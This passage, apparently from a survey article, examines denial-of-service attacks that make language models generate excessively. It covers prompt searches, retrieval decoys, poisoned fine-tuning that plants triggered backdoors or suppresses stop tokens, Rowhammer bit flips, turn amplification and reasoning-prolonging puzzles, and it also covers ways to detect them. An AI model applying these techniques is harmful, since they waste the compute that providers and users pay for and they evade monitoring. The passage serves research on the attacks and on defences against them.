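VidDoS extends the idea to video. It trains one visual patch in advance that can be placed on any video, so the attack needs no new search each time and can keep up with a live stream. The survey gives an increase of more than 205 times in tokens but only about 15 times in response time. Processing the video takes time however short the answer is, which probably explains part of the difference. The normal answer must also be very short for tokens to increase that much. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, for example, it could be no longer than 19.

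Gu and colleagues report that small changes to a recording also made speech recognition up to 40 times slower by lengthening the transcript, and that altered text made speech synthesis up to five times slower.

### What an attacker can do with queries alone

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, a benchmark from December 2025, tests attackers who can only send prompts and read the replies, though they do know how the model splits text into tokens. Its main measure is the over-generation factor, the length of the output divided by the length of the model's context window:

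$$\text{OGF}=\frac{L}{C}$$

The benchmark also records how often the output exceeds one, two or four context windows, and how often it stalls, meaning it reaches the token limit without a stop token. Tail length is the number of tokens after the last new eight-token sequence, which shows how long the model has been repeating itself.

One of the two attackers is an evolutionary search over prompts of three to seven tokens, all English words. It scores each prompt by the length of the reply, minus a small penalty for each token in the prompt and a large penalty for each token by which the reply falls short of the limit. It then recombines the higher-scoring half of the prompts and repeats. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, 52.1% of replies to its prompts exceeded the context window, compared with 33.3% for prompts that explicitly asked for endless babble and 13.9% for random words.

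The paper says that the search beat every simpler method on all three models it tested, but its results for a DeepSeek coding model contradict this. On that model, 13.3% of the outputs from evolved prompts exceeded the context window, compared with 16.3% from random words. On the base version of Llama 2, the evolved prompts were only slightly ahead. Adding the prompts to ordinary instructions halved their success rate on Phi-3-mini, to 25.3%.

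The other attacker is a small neural network that learns by trial and error to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens. It practised on the base version of Llama 2 and then attacked four models, with a limit of 16,384 tokens:

| Model | Average length, no attack | Average length, attack | Over one context window, attack | Stalled, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 1,477 | 8,342 | 88.2% | 28.7% |
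| Llama 2 13B, chat | 369 | 2,055 | 35.2% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 79.4% | 46.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 72.9% | 0.3% |

The larger Llama 2 model, which had chat training, wrote more than five times as much as usual but always stopped before the limit. The benchmark has models continue plain text, so its results, like Engorgio's, may overstate the danger to chat services.

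The over-generation factor is also a poor way to compare old models with new ones. An output of 16,384 tokens gives a factor of 4 on a model with a 4,096-token window and 0.13 on one with a 128,000-token window, even though the newer model may use more computing time. A factor above 1 is possible only if the software allows output past the context window. The benchmark includes no model with at least 30 billion parameters or a window of at least 32,000 tokens.

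### Documents that a chatbot retrieves

If a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, an attacker can lengthen the reply by placing text in one of them, without sending the chatbot anything. Gu and colleagues describe one such attack, RA-ICA, which increased token use by up to 13.1 times, succeeded more than 90% of the time and left the answers correct. Another, DrainCode, targets programs that retrieve example code before generating new code. It made outputs 3 to 10 times longer, and 95% to 99% of the resulting code still passed its tests.

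In these attacks, an innocent user makes the request and often gets a good answer, so there may be little reason to suspect anything. A user who pays by the token also pays for the extra text. *Chatter Attack* makes a similar point about polluted documents and about dishonest companies that pass customers' requests on to a model. But Gu and colleagues note that an attack through a polluted document depends on getting it into the collection, on the search system selecting it, and on any filters that check whether a source is trustworthy.

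Retrieval can also cause a loop by accident, which is how Hammouri and colleagues discovered the problem. They built 20 test systems from ten people's email archives and two small models, and asked 200 nonsensical questions. About 0.1% of the questions led to endless loops, or about four cases if that rate covers all 4,000 combinations of system and question. In every loop, the retrieved emails contained repeated text, such as a header or greeting.

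The paper describes these loops as occurring naturally, but the setup was fairly artificial. The questions were strange, and the systems were told to answer with nonsense made from the retrieved text, an instruction no company would give its chatbot. The experiment does show that repeated passages in retrieved documents can start a loop without an attacker, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

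### Making a model doubt itself

*Chatter Attack*, from November 2026, makes a model keep reconsidering its answer instead of repeating itself. It works best on models that write out their reasoning. It searches for 20 tokens to put before a question, using an objective with three parts. The first makes the model likely to open with a short phrase that expresses doubt. The second increases the model's attention to that phrase later, especially after words such as "wait" and "however". The third raises the model's uncertainty about each next token.

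This method handles long outputs by specifying only a few words at the start. After a model writes an expression of doubt, it tends to check its work, and each check can lead to more doubt. On a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the first part of the objective alone raised the average length of answers to a set of school mathematics problems from 424 tokens to 8,088. All three parts together raised it to 13,346 tokens, or 31.5 times the normal length.

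The reason for raising uncertainty follows from the softmax. If $h_t$ is the stop probability at step *t*, then

$$\log h_t=\Delta_t-H_t$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the stop token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits, and $H_t$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary. Unless the stop token's relative score rises as well, more entropy means a lower chance of stopping. In the extreme case, a model with no preference among 100,000 tokens would stop with a probability of one in 100,000.

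*Chatter Attack* also proves a lower bound on the expected length. Suppose the opening phrase has *M* tokens and appears with probability *P*, the limit leaves room for *R* more tokens, and the stop probability never exceeds *q* after the phrase. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}]\ge P\left(M+\frac{1-(1-q)^R}{q}\right)$$

With a ten-token phrase that appears 80% of the time, a limit of 16,384 tokens and a *q* of one in 10,000, the expected length is at least about 6,450 tokens. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the stop probability stays low at every later step, which is the hardest part to prove. The argument that attention to the opening phrase keeps that probability low relies on an approximation and patterns in the experiments.

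The headline figure of 31.5 is also the highest of nine results. Answers to three sets of problems became 1.7 to 3.3 times longer on QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and 4.9 to 8.1 times longer on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy usually fell, mainly because many responses reached the token limit before giving an answer.

The same tests show that an attack can work much less well on newer models. The repetition attack by Geiping and colleagues had made Llama 2's responses 47 times longer, but it less than tripled the length of the small DeepSeek model's answers to the school problems. QwQ-32B's answers to the same problems became slightly shorter.

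### Tests on commercial models

An attacker usually lacks access to a commercial model's parameters, but a prompt made for an open model may work on it anyway. Li and colleagues raised the success rate by tuning each prompt on two Llama 3 models at once. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 43% of these prompts succeeded on DeepSeek-V3 and 37% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 22% and 10% of prompts tuned on just one Llama 3 model.

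Those percentages are based on the lenient count of three responses out of 16. The average response length rose from 341 to 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 and from 437 to 894 on Gemini. If every response was either a normal length or ran to the limit, about a third of DeepSeek's and just over a quarter of Gemini's ran to the limit. This is still notable because the attacker never had access to either model's parameters.

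*Chatter Attack* tuned prompts on small open models, then sent them to two commercial services. OpenAI's o3 wrote 1.9 to 2.7 times as much as usual. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 24% more on one set of problems and 42% more on another, though the 24% increase was within the margin of error.

The newest model in any of these tests is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. *Chatter Attack* used a version of its search that needs no gradients, and reports these average lengths:

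| Task | Normal length | Under attack | Multiple | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 | 2,620 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 | 9,336 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 | 7,310 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 | 3,815 |

So a large model with extensive training after pretraining is still vulnerable. But none of these studies attacked a 2026 model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Chatter Attack* also reports that its method is less effective on chat models that don't write out their reasoning.

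A larger multiple also doesn't mean that the attack added more tokens. The school problems had by far the largest multiple because their normal answers are so short. The terminal tasks had the smallest, but the attack added more than three times as many tokens to each of them as to each school problem.

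## Models altered so that they do not stop, 2024 to 2026

An attacker who relies on prompts has to send a new one for each long reply, and often pays for the tokens. If the model has a fault that keeps it from stopping, other people's ordinary questions can trigger long replies, and those people or the provider pay for them. An attacker can plant such a fault through the training data or by changing the stored parameters, and a developer can cause one by mistake.

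### Training examples without a stop token

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, altered 1% of the examples in a standard question-and-answer dataset, then fine-tuned four open chat models on it. Each altered example had a short trigger phrase in the question and no stop token after the answer. They aimed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses the trigger.

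At each position in a training example, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the logits. If $p_{\text{stop}}$ is the probability that the model gave to stopping, the adjustment to the stop token's logit is proportional to

$$\begin{cases}1-p_{\text{stop}} & \text{if the next token is the stop token}\\ -p_{\text{stop}} & \text{if it is any other token}\end{cases}$$

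An ordinary training example therefore raises the stop token's logit at the end of the answer, and deleting the stop token removes that increase. Every other token in the example lowers the logit, but only slightly in the middle of a sentence, where $p_{\text{stop}}$ is already close to zero. The decrease matters mainly where the model gives stopping a substantial probability but the example continues.

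An answer that merely lacks its stop token contains few such places, and the other 99% of the examples still teach the model to stop. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested two stronger versions. In one, they replaced the answers with patterns that have no natural end, such as counting. In the other, they kept the normal answers but added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L=\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i^{\text{stop}}+L_{\text{next}}$$

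Here $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual next-token objective, *K* is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the stop token's logit down in proportion to $1-p_{\text{stop}}$, so the push stays strong even when stopping is already unlikely. At a stop probability of 0.1%, with $\lambda=1$, it is about 1,000 times stronger than the push from $L_{\text{next}}$. Only someone who controls the training program, such as a person who publishes a fine-tuned model for download, can add the penalty.

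The table shows the average response length in tokens when the question contained the trigger. The limit was 16,384.

| Model | No poisoning | Stop token removed | Endless patterns | Stop penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 135 | 135 | 3,913–4,533 | 16,384 |
| Llama 2 13B | 117 | 107 | 3,024–4,383 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3 8B | 153 | 152 | 5,080–8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 2,843 | 8,500–9,636 | 16,384 |

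Removing the stop token alone had no effect on three of the four models. Removing it from 5% of the examples instead of 1% raised Llama 2 7B's average response length to about 2,100 tokens. With the penalty, one altered example in a thousand was enough to make every triggered response from that model run to the limit.

Without the trigger, answers kept roughly their usual length and quality, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. Only the penalty at 10% poisoning also affected normal answers, tripling their length.

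It is unknown whether the backdoor survives later safety training. Gu and colleagues write in their survey that it does, but Gao and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Poisoning without a trigger phrase

A customer who fine-tunes a commercial model can usually supply examples but cannot change the training objective. Gao and colleagues worked within this limit when they attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than a dollar. They used ten examples. Nine were normal, and the tenth paired a request to repeat something with an answer as long as the models' output limit.

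Before the poisoning, the two models wrote about 500 to 600 tokens when asked for very long repetitions. Afterwards, they averaged 16,384 tokens, the maximum. Part of this length came from following the prompt, since the main test asked for between 13,386 and 16,833 repetitions. But the models also reached the limit when the researchers changed the number, which suggests that they had learned to keep repeating regardless of the count.

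This attack is narrower than a backdoor with a trigger phrase, because someone still has to ask for repetition. It did not affect ordinary answers. Single poisoned examples based on a long article, source code or a recursive pattern failed, with outputs averaging only 157 to 1,433 tokens.

Gao and colleagues also poisoned agents, which are models that act through software tools. After they altered 1% of a coding agent's training examples, the agent responded to the trigger in every test by writing a program that contained an infinite loop. At 0.1%, the attack succeeded 23% of the time on one set of programming tasks and 98% of the time on another. The model's text still ends normally, so a token limit does not stop the loop, and the operator needs a time-out on the program.

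A poisoned model can also write too much and still stop. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes an attack in which the word "Briefly" makes a model write document summaries that are several times too long but still fluent and accurate. The altered training examples pair requests for a brief summary with long summaries. Many synonyms of "Briefly" have the same effect, so innocent users would trigger it often. Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor in a driving model that a reflection in the camera image can activate, and *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a trigger whose strength determines how long a model reasons.

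### Stop tokens lost by accident

A developer who forgets to include stop tokens in fine-tuning data creates much the same examples as Gao and colleagues did by removing them. Their results suggest that a few missing tokens are often harmless, but that some models tolerate fewer than others. Mistral kept generating text when 1% of the examples lacked the token, while Llama 2 7B did so only at a higher share.

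The comparison is imperfect because all their incomplete examples contained the trigger, so ordinary questions were not affected. In an accident, stop tokens could be missing from any example, so any question might produce a runaway answer. If every example lacks the token, the new data does not train the model to stop, and its ability to stop depends on its earlier training.

Users whose model won't stop writing often cannot tell why. In the Hugging Face post *Model Continuously Generating Text After Completing Task*, endrikacupaj described an eight-billion-parameter IBM Granite model that sometimes kept writing after it had answered. The user's instructions included several worked examples, and the model would go on to invent more. Raising the temperature sometimes helped. The user worked around the problem by setting a token limit and trimming the responses.

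An IBM developer suggested running the model in a simple loop outside vLLM, with special tokens visible in the output. If a stop token appears in the middle of the text, the software ignored it, as happened to Techinix. If no stop token appears, the fault is more likely in the model or the prompt. The discussion ended without a result, so it does not show that IBM's training data lacked stop tokens.

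### A few flipped bits

An attacker can also alter a model after training, while it is running. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed between one and four bits in each of ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. When each model was then asked 100 ordinary questions, between 90% and 100% of the responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Changing one bit in Llama 3 8B, which normally averaged 260 tokens per response, made it reach the limit on every question.

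So small a change is enough because a model computes the stop token's logit from one row of numbers. At each step, the network summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. The logit is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a stored weight:

$$z_{\text{stop}}=\sum_j w_j h_j$$

Changing one weight by $\delta$ changes the logit by $\delta h_j$. If $h_j$ tends to be large when a text is ready to end, altering that one weight lowers the logit at exactly those points, whatever the question was.

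The models stored each weight as a whole number from -128 to 127, so flipping the leading bit shifts a weight by 128 units, slightly more than the largest weight in the layer. A weight of 20, for example, becomes -108. If the flip lowers a weight by 0.2 and the matching number in the hidden state is 50, the stop token's logit falls by 10, and a stop probability of 99% drops to about 0.45%.

Every other token has its own row, so the result is close to a negative logit bias whose strength varies with the text. Flipping bits elsewhere in the network has less predictable effects. In early trials, Yan and colleagues often got incoherent symbols or made the calculation fail.

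Random sampling weakens the attack. At a temperature of 1, only 71% of Llama 3's responses reached the limit. If the chance of stopping were the same at every token, it would be about 1 in 6,000, and greedy decoding would never select a stop token that unlikely.

The attacker in this scenario needs to know the model's parameters and rent space on the same physical server. The attacker then uses Rowhammer, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Yan and colleagues rely on earlier research for this hardware step. They measured what happens once the bits have changed, but not how easily someone could carry out the whole attack on a commercial service.

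### What the altered models wrote

Because the flips suppress the stop token and leave the other logits unchanged, *BitHydra* also has some of the best available examples of what chat models write when they cannot stop. When asked for the capital of France, Llama 3 answered correctly and added a paragraph about museums, UNESCO and tourism. It then praised the city in increasingly similar sentences until it was repeating itself.

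The other published examples took different paths:

- Samantha, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, explained linear regression, wrote feedback complimenting the explanation, signed it "Theodore", and continued with an exchange of thanks and good wishes.
- Vicuna listed countries in the western hemisphere, moved on to Pacific islands such as Palau, and then started the list again.
- A small Qwen model described a computer motherboard, then invented a new set of instructions and a question about rocks. It answered that question and asked it again.

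These examples fit the earlier evidence that models tend to elaborate first and loop later, but Yan and colleagues don't report how often each of the four patterns occurred. They also warn that the long outputs sometimes revealed hidden instructions. The instructions in the Qwen example are stock phrases that the model could have learned in training, so they are weak evidence of a leak.

Yan and colleagues describe the altered text as fluent and the attack as generally stealthy. They measured reading ease and grammatical errors, but neither measure would detect a correct sentence repeated a hundred times. Anyone who reads such a response to the end will notice the repetition.

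### Longer conversations with shorter replies

In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) altered models to waste computing time through what they call turn amplification. Every reply ends normally, but instead of answering, the model outputs a request for clarification, then a request for more detail in the next reply, and so on.

In the tests, a second language model played the user, answered the questions, and judged after each reply whether the original request had been met. Conversations ended after at most ten turns. The table gives averages for Llama 3 8B on general questions. The last column is the total output divided by the number of turns.

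| Version | Turns | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.1 | 52 | 302 | 275 |
| 25 flipped bits | 2.7 | 1,544 | 450 | 167 |
| Fine-tuned | 8.4 | 6,069 | 979 | 117 |

The fine-tuned model's total output more than tripled and its input grew more than a hundredfold, although its replies were less than half as long as normal. A monitor that measured only single responses would therefore have recorded an improvement.

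The input grows so quickly because the model has to process the whole conversation again at each turn. If every user message has *u* tokens and every reply has *r*, the total input over *T* turns is

$$\frac{uT(T+1)}{2}+\frac{rT(T-1)}{2}$$

With messages of 50 tokens and replies of 120, one turn needs 50 input tokens and ten turns need 8,150 in total. Services that store the processed conversation between turns can avoid reprocessing some of these tokens.

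The experiment's main weakness is that its simulated user never loses patience, whereas a real person might leave after the third question. Coalson and colleagues say that they measured a model's tendency to prolong conversations, not whether people would put up with it. The fine-tuned models were also conspicuous on school mathematics, where at most four of 250 conversations produced a valid answer. Flipping bits had much less effect there, raising Llama 3's average only to 1.5 turns.

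Limits on response length do not address this attack. When Coalson and colleagues instructed the fine-tuned model to answer directly, it still took 8.7 turns. Adding five examples of direct answers reduced this to 7.0, but made even harmless conversations with the unaltered model far more expensive. Cost is better measured in tokens per completed request, with abandoned conversations counted separately.

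### What a defender can inspect

An input filter can't detect these attacks when the user's question is normal, but an operator can check the model's parameters against a trusted copy. Yan and colleagues tested two other protections, further fine-tuning and limiting the range of the weights, and found that they mostly failed to stop the attack. They recommend regular integrity checks. These checks have to cover the copy in memory, because Rowhammer can change it while the file on disk stays intact. They also have to cover the whole model, because the bits that cause turn amplification may be outside the stop token's row.

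A checksum cannot expose a model that its publisher poisoned before release, because the downloaded file is the one the publisher intended. Testing may not expose it either. A few routine questions with short answers should reveal the bit flips in *BitHydra*, which affect almost every question, but a backdoor takes effect only when the tester happens to use the trigger, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains. That paper's title suggests looking for the trigger in the parameters instead. The trigger may not be a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it is the length of the input, which a search for suspicious words would miss.

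*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests another detection method, feeding a model's output back to it as if a user had written it. Models with a backdoor for stealing data drifted towards asking for data, and some produced degenerate text, which clean models never did. But 80% of the user messages in the backdoored models' training data contained a trigger, and the method could be much less sensitive if only 1% or less did.

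Before fine-tuning a model themselves, developers can check that every training example ends with the correct stop token and look for unusually long answers. The poisoned example in the GPT-4o experiment would have been easy to spot, since it was one of only ten and its answer filled the entire output limit.

Operators can monitor a deployed model for a rise in the share of responses that end at the token limit, and for conversations that take more turns than before. As Gu and colleagues note, a token limit enforced outside the model still cuts off each response. Containing turn amplification, however, requires a limit on the whole conversation.

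## Reasoning models and the token that ends their thinking, 2025 to 2026

In each response, a reasoning model writes out its working and closes it with an end-of-thinking token, then writes an answer and closes that with a stop token. The model predicts both tokens, and an attacker can suppress either one alone. Suppressing the stop token gives the user an answer followed by unwanted text, while suppressing the end-of-thinking token may leave the user with no answer.

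Suppose a model has a one in 2,000 chance of ending its reasoning at each token, and the software allows 4,096 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. About 13% of responses will reach the limit before the answer begins. If a prompt makes the end-of-thinking token ten times less likely, that share rises to about 81%, even though the model would still stop normally at the end of an answer.

### Suppression as a tool

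The first wide use of this kind of suppression was to improve answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, each with reasoning written by a Google model. They controlled how long it reasoned with a method they called budget forcing. The software inserts the end-of-thinking token to cut the reasoning short. To extend the reasoning, it blocks that token when the model would produce it and adds the word "Wait" instead. It does this a set number of times and then lets the model finish.

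In one example, the model counted the letter "r" in "raspberry", got two, and tried to stop. The software then added "Wait", and the model reread the question, counted again and answered three.

Budget forcing raised the model's score from 50% to 56.7% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The model answered 17 problems correctly instead of 15, so the gain could easily be luck. The improvement levelled off by the sixth suppression. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the token too often can send the model into repetitive loops, and the context window also limits how long the model can keep reasoning.

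They also compared different words, blocking the token twice each time:

| Change to the decoder | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Token blocked, nothing added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Token blocked, "Alternatively" added | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Token blocked, "Hmm" added | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
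| Token blocked, "Wait" added | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Blocking the token without adding anything improved none of the three test scores and led to 14 fewer correct answers on MATH-500. As with an ordinary stop token, the continuations left after a ban may be poor. Adding "Wait" gives the model a word that usually comes before a check in its training examples. "Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem, so there is little evidence that this particular word matters.

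Long reasoning can also be a sign that a model has made mistakes. When Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses until one fit within a length limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect the short solutions came from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while the long ones contained mistakes and backtracking.

### When more reasoning stops helping

Later researchers have adapted the method. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a special token whose meaning the model learns through trial and error. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a decoder that gently raises the probability that the model will end its reasoning once it has used about 95% of the budget, then forces it to end at the limit. If the model tries to end its reasoning early, the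 decoder can substitute "wait" only once.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) pushed the method much further on three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as repeated suppression lengthened the reasoning from 385 tokens to 1,100. It then fell to 70.3% as the reasoning grew to 15,980 tokens. All three models showed the same rise and fall on three sets of mathematics problems.

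They explain this with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers have a spread of $\sigma^2$ around a centre that lies a distance *d* from the correct answer, and the scoring allows a tolerance of $\sigma_r^2$. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma^2+\sigma_r^2)}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma^2+\sigma_r^2)}\right)$$

This is highest when $\sigma^2+\sigma_r^2=d^2$. If the centre is far from the correct answer, spreading the answers out puts more of them near it, up to a point. If the centre is already close, more spread only lowers the value. Ghosal and colleagues propose that each "Wait" increases the spread, and they found that their smallest model's answers became more varied as its reasoning grew longer.

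They conclude that the early gains are an illusion, because the model has become more random and not better at reasoning. That seems too strong. A user who gets more correct answers benefits whatever the cause, and points on a line are a poor model of mathematics problems, where a nearly correct answer is still wrong. But their practical advice, to run several independent attempts and take the most common answer, is well supported. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, this gave up to 22% higher accuracy than extending one attempt.

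Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that extending one attempt works better than taking a vote among the answers from several. But they extended attempts by their fine-tuned model and took votes among answers from the original Qwen model, so the extra training could explain the difference.

### Attacks that prolong reasoning

An attacker who cannot control the decoder has to give the model something to reason about. The end-of-thinking token then stays improbable because the reasoning is unfinished, so the attacker doesn't need to target the token directly.

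Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, hide a decoy puzzle in a document that a chatbot or coding agent will read while it answers someone else's question. If $R(q,z)$ is the number of reasoning tokens for question *q* and document *z*, the attacker looks for an altered document $z^*$ that satisfies

$$R(q,z^*)\gg R(q,z)$$

while leaving the answer essentially the same. Puzzles that people find hard are not always the most effective. Three reasoning models averaged 21,080 tokens on Sudoku puzzles but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check and redo.

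In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who sends the puzzles directly. They trained a language model to write short puzzles that would make other models reason for as long as possible. The search for sponge examples slows down as the examples improve. To avoid this, they also trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from a model's internal state. A prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds, while running the model to the end took between 23 and 191 seconds. The predictions were imperfect, but they only had to rank the puzzles. Their correlation with the true length was 0.75 on the model used for training and 0.56 on another.

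*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original question but disguises some of its characters, so the model has to decode them before it can answer. *ThinkTrap* searches for 20-token prompts without starting from a puzzle, using only the length of each reply as a guide.

### What each multiple is measured against

These studies report very different multiples, largely because they start from different baselines. In the table, the OverThink figures count only reasoning tokens and the others count the whole response.

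| Attack and target | Compared with | Baseline tokens | Tokens under attack | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink, o1 | Same SQuAD question, unaltered document | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| OverThink, o1 | Same FreshQA question, unaltered document | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| ReasoningBomb, ten models | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 18,759 | 16 |
| ReasoningBomb, ten models | Everyday reasoning questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 18,759 | 4.4 |
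| ReasoningBomb, ten models | AIME 2024 problems | 11,926 | 18,759 | 1.6 |
| ExtendAttack, o3 | Same programming task (HumanEval), undisguised | 757 | 1,928 | 2.5 |
| ExtendAttack, o3 | Same AIME 2025 problem, undisguised | 10,469 | 12,619 | 1.2 |

OverThink's multiple of 46 is the highest for any model and dataset in its main test. The decoy added about 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on SQuAD, which asks about short passages, and about 6,600 on FreshQA, which asks factual questions about longer web pages. The multiple is much larger on SQuAD because those questions normally need little reasoning. Across nine models, the multiple ranged from 13 to 46 on SQuAD and from 3 to 13 on FreshQA.

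ReasoningBomb claims that its attack makes responses 6 to 7 times longer, which matches a comparison with the average for its two sets of everyday questions. Compared with responses to AIME problems, which any student might send, the attack's responses were only 1.6 times longer. On one model, Kimi K2, the AIME problems drew longer responses than the attack did. Before the puzzle-writing model was trained for the attack, its puzzles already drew an average of 12,201 tokens, so the training added about 54%. The attack's average response length also varied widely among commercial models, at 6,783 tokens for GPT-5, 21,646 for Gemini 3 and 24,701 for Claude 4.5.

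Liu and colleagues also report that the ratio of output length to prompt length is 287 for their attack. The higher this ratio, the less an attacker has to send to get an output of a given length. For an AIME problem, the ratio is 97.

*ThinkTrap* reports the length of each reply as a share of a 4,096-token limit, without comparing it with the length of normal answers. Replies to its prompts came close to the limit on most of the eight models tested. A limit that low can't show whether the reasoning would have gone on indefinitely, as the "infinite thinking" in the paper's subtitle suggests. DeepSeek-R1, one of the targets, averaged 6,407 tokens on everyday reasoning questions in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a 4,096-token reply isn't unusually long for that model.

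For several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, *ThinkTrap* needed a search budget of only 10,000 tokens. That is enough for just two full-length replies and perhaps a few short ones, so effective prompts for these models cannot have been hard to find. The attack also worked on a small Llama 3.2 model that does not reason before it answers, so the end-of-thinking token does not explain all of the extra length.

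Its prompts rarely worked on unrelated models. Prompts tuned on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning usually drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models, but they worked much better on Qwen models trained on the same reasoning. The weakness therefore seems to come from the reasoning examples rather than the network's design.

An attack can also lengthen the answer and leave the reasoning short. When Liu and colleagues tested an older method, AutoDoS, responses averaged 11,585 tokens, but the reasoning models in the test wrote only 1,187 tokens of reasoning. A monitor that tracked only the reasoning would have missed most of the output.

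### Why a correct answer hides the attack

In OverThink, the person asking the question is innocent and might complain about a wrong answer, so the attacker wants the model to solve the decoy, say nothing about it, and answer correctly. On SQuAD, accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point for eight of the nine models, while Grok's fell from 100% to 90%. Accuracy fell more on harder tasks, with Claude 3.7's dropping from 80% to 66% on murder mysteries.

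OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the full reasoning, so users see a good answer that took a little longer. Users who pay a fixed monthly fee see no change in their bill. The company that runs the chatbot pays for the extra tokens, but checking the quality of its answers would not reveal the problem. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that a monitor needs other signals, such as timing, repetition or truncated output.

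Length alone is a poor sign of an attack, because some legitimate questions need a lot of reasoning. An alarm set at 7,000 tokens would catch the attack on o1 but would also go off for many mathematics problems. Comparing the length with what is normal for the question would work better, since 7,440 tokens is strange for a question that normally takes 160, but that requires a good estimate of the normal length.

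In ReasoningBomb, the attacker is the user, so nobody needs the answer to be correct, but the puzzle has to look like a legitimate request. A detector that examined both prompts and responses flagged 1.6% of the attacks on one Qwen model and 1.1% of genuine AIME problems, so it could barely tell them apart.

Answers produced under ExtendAttack look normal. On programming tasks, o3 solved 98.2% of the disguised versions and 97.6% of the originals, though its score on AIME 2025 fell from 90% to 83.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. But the question contains strings of coded characters and a note explaining how to read them, which a person or a simple filter would notice.

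Zhu and colleagues dispute that OverThink is stealthy. When they added its decoy to programming tasks, o3 appeared to identify it as irrelevant and produced almost no extra text. QwQ-32B produced much more, but its accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 66.7% to 15.3%. These tests used a fixed decoy and tasks with no retrieved documents, whereas Kumar and colleagues had designed OverThink for a different setting. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb hardly lengthened o1's reasoning in their own setting, so an attack built for one setting evidently can't be relied on in another.

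A later version of *OverThink* covers coding agents. With a decoy in an instruction file that the agent read, reasoning rose from 186 tokens to 795 in OpenAI's Codex, from 225 to 622 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and from 722 to 9,175 in OpenCode, an open-source agent running Kimi K2.6. Every program still passed its tests. The agents also wrote extra files to work out the decoy, so a developer looking through the project could have found traces of it.

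Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. GPT-5 used about 3,600, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. These results show that newer models still have the weakness. But the trend depends on which older model is used for comparison, because o1 used 7,150 tokens on the same kind of question.

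### Reasoning that continues after its end token

The opposite intervention, inserting the end-of-thinking token early, does not always stop a model from reasoning. Because reasoning takes a lot of computation, some programs insert the token when they detect signs that the model has settled on an answer. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on four open models with five sets of mathematics and science questions. In some responses, the model kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer and later produced its own end-of-thinking token.

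| Model | Second end token, method 1 (DEER) | Second end token, method 2 (DynaSoR) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
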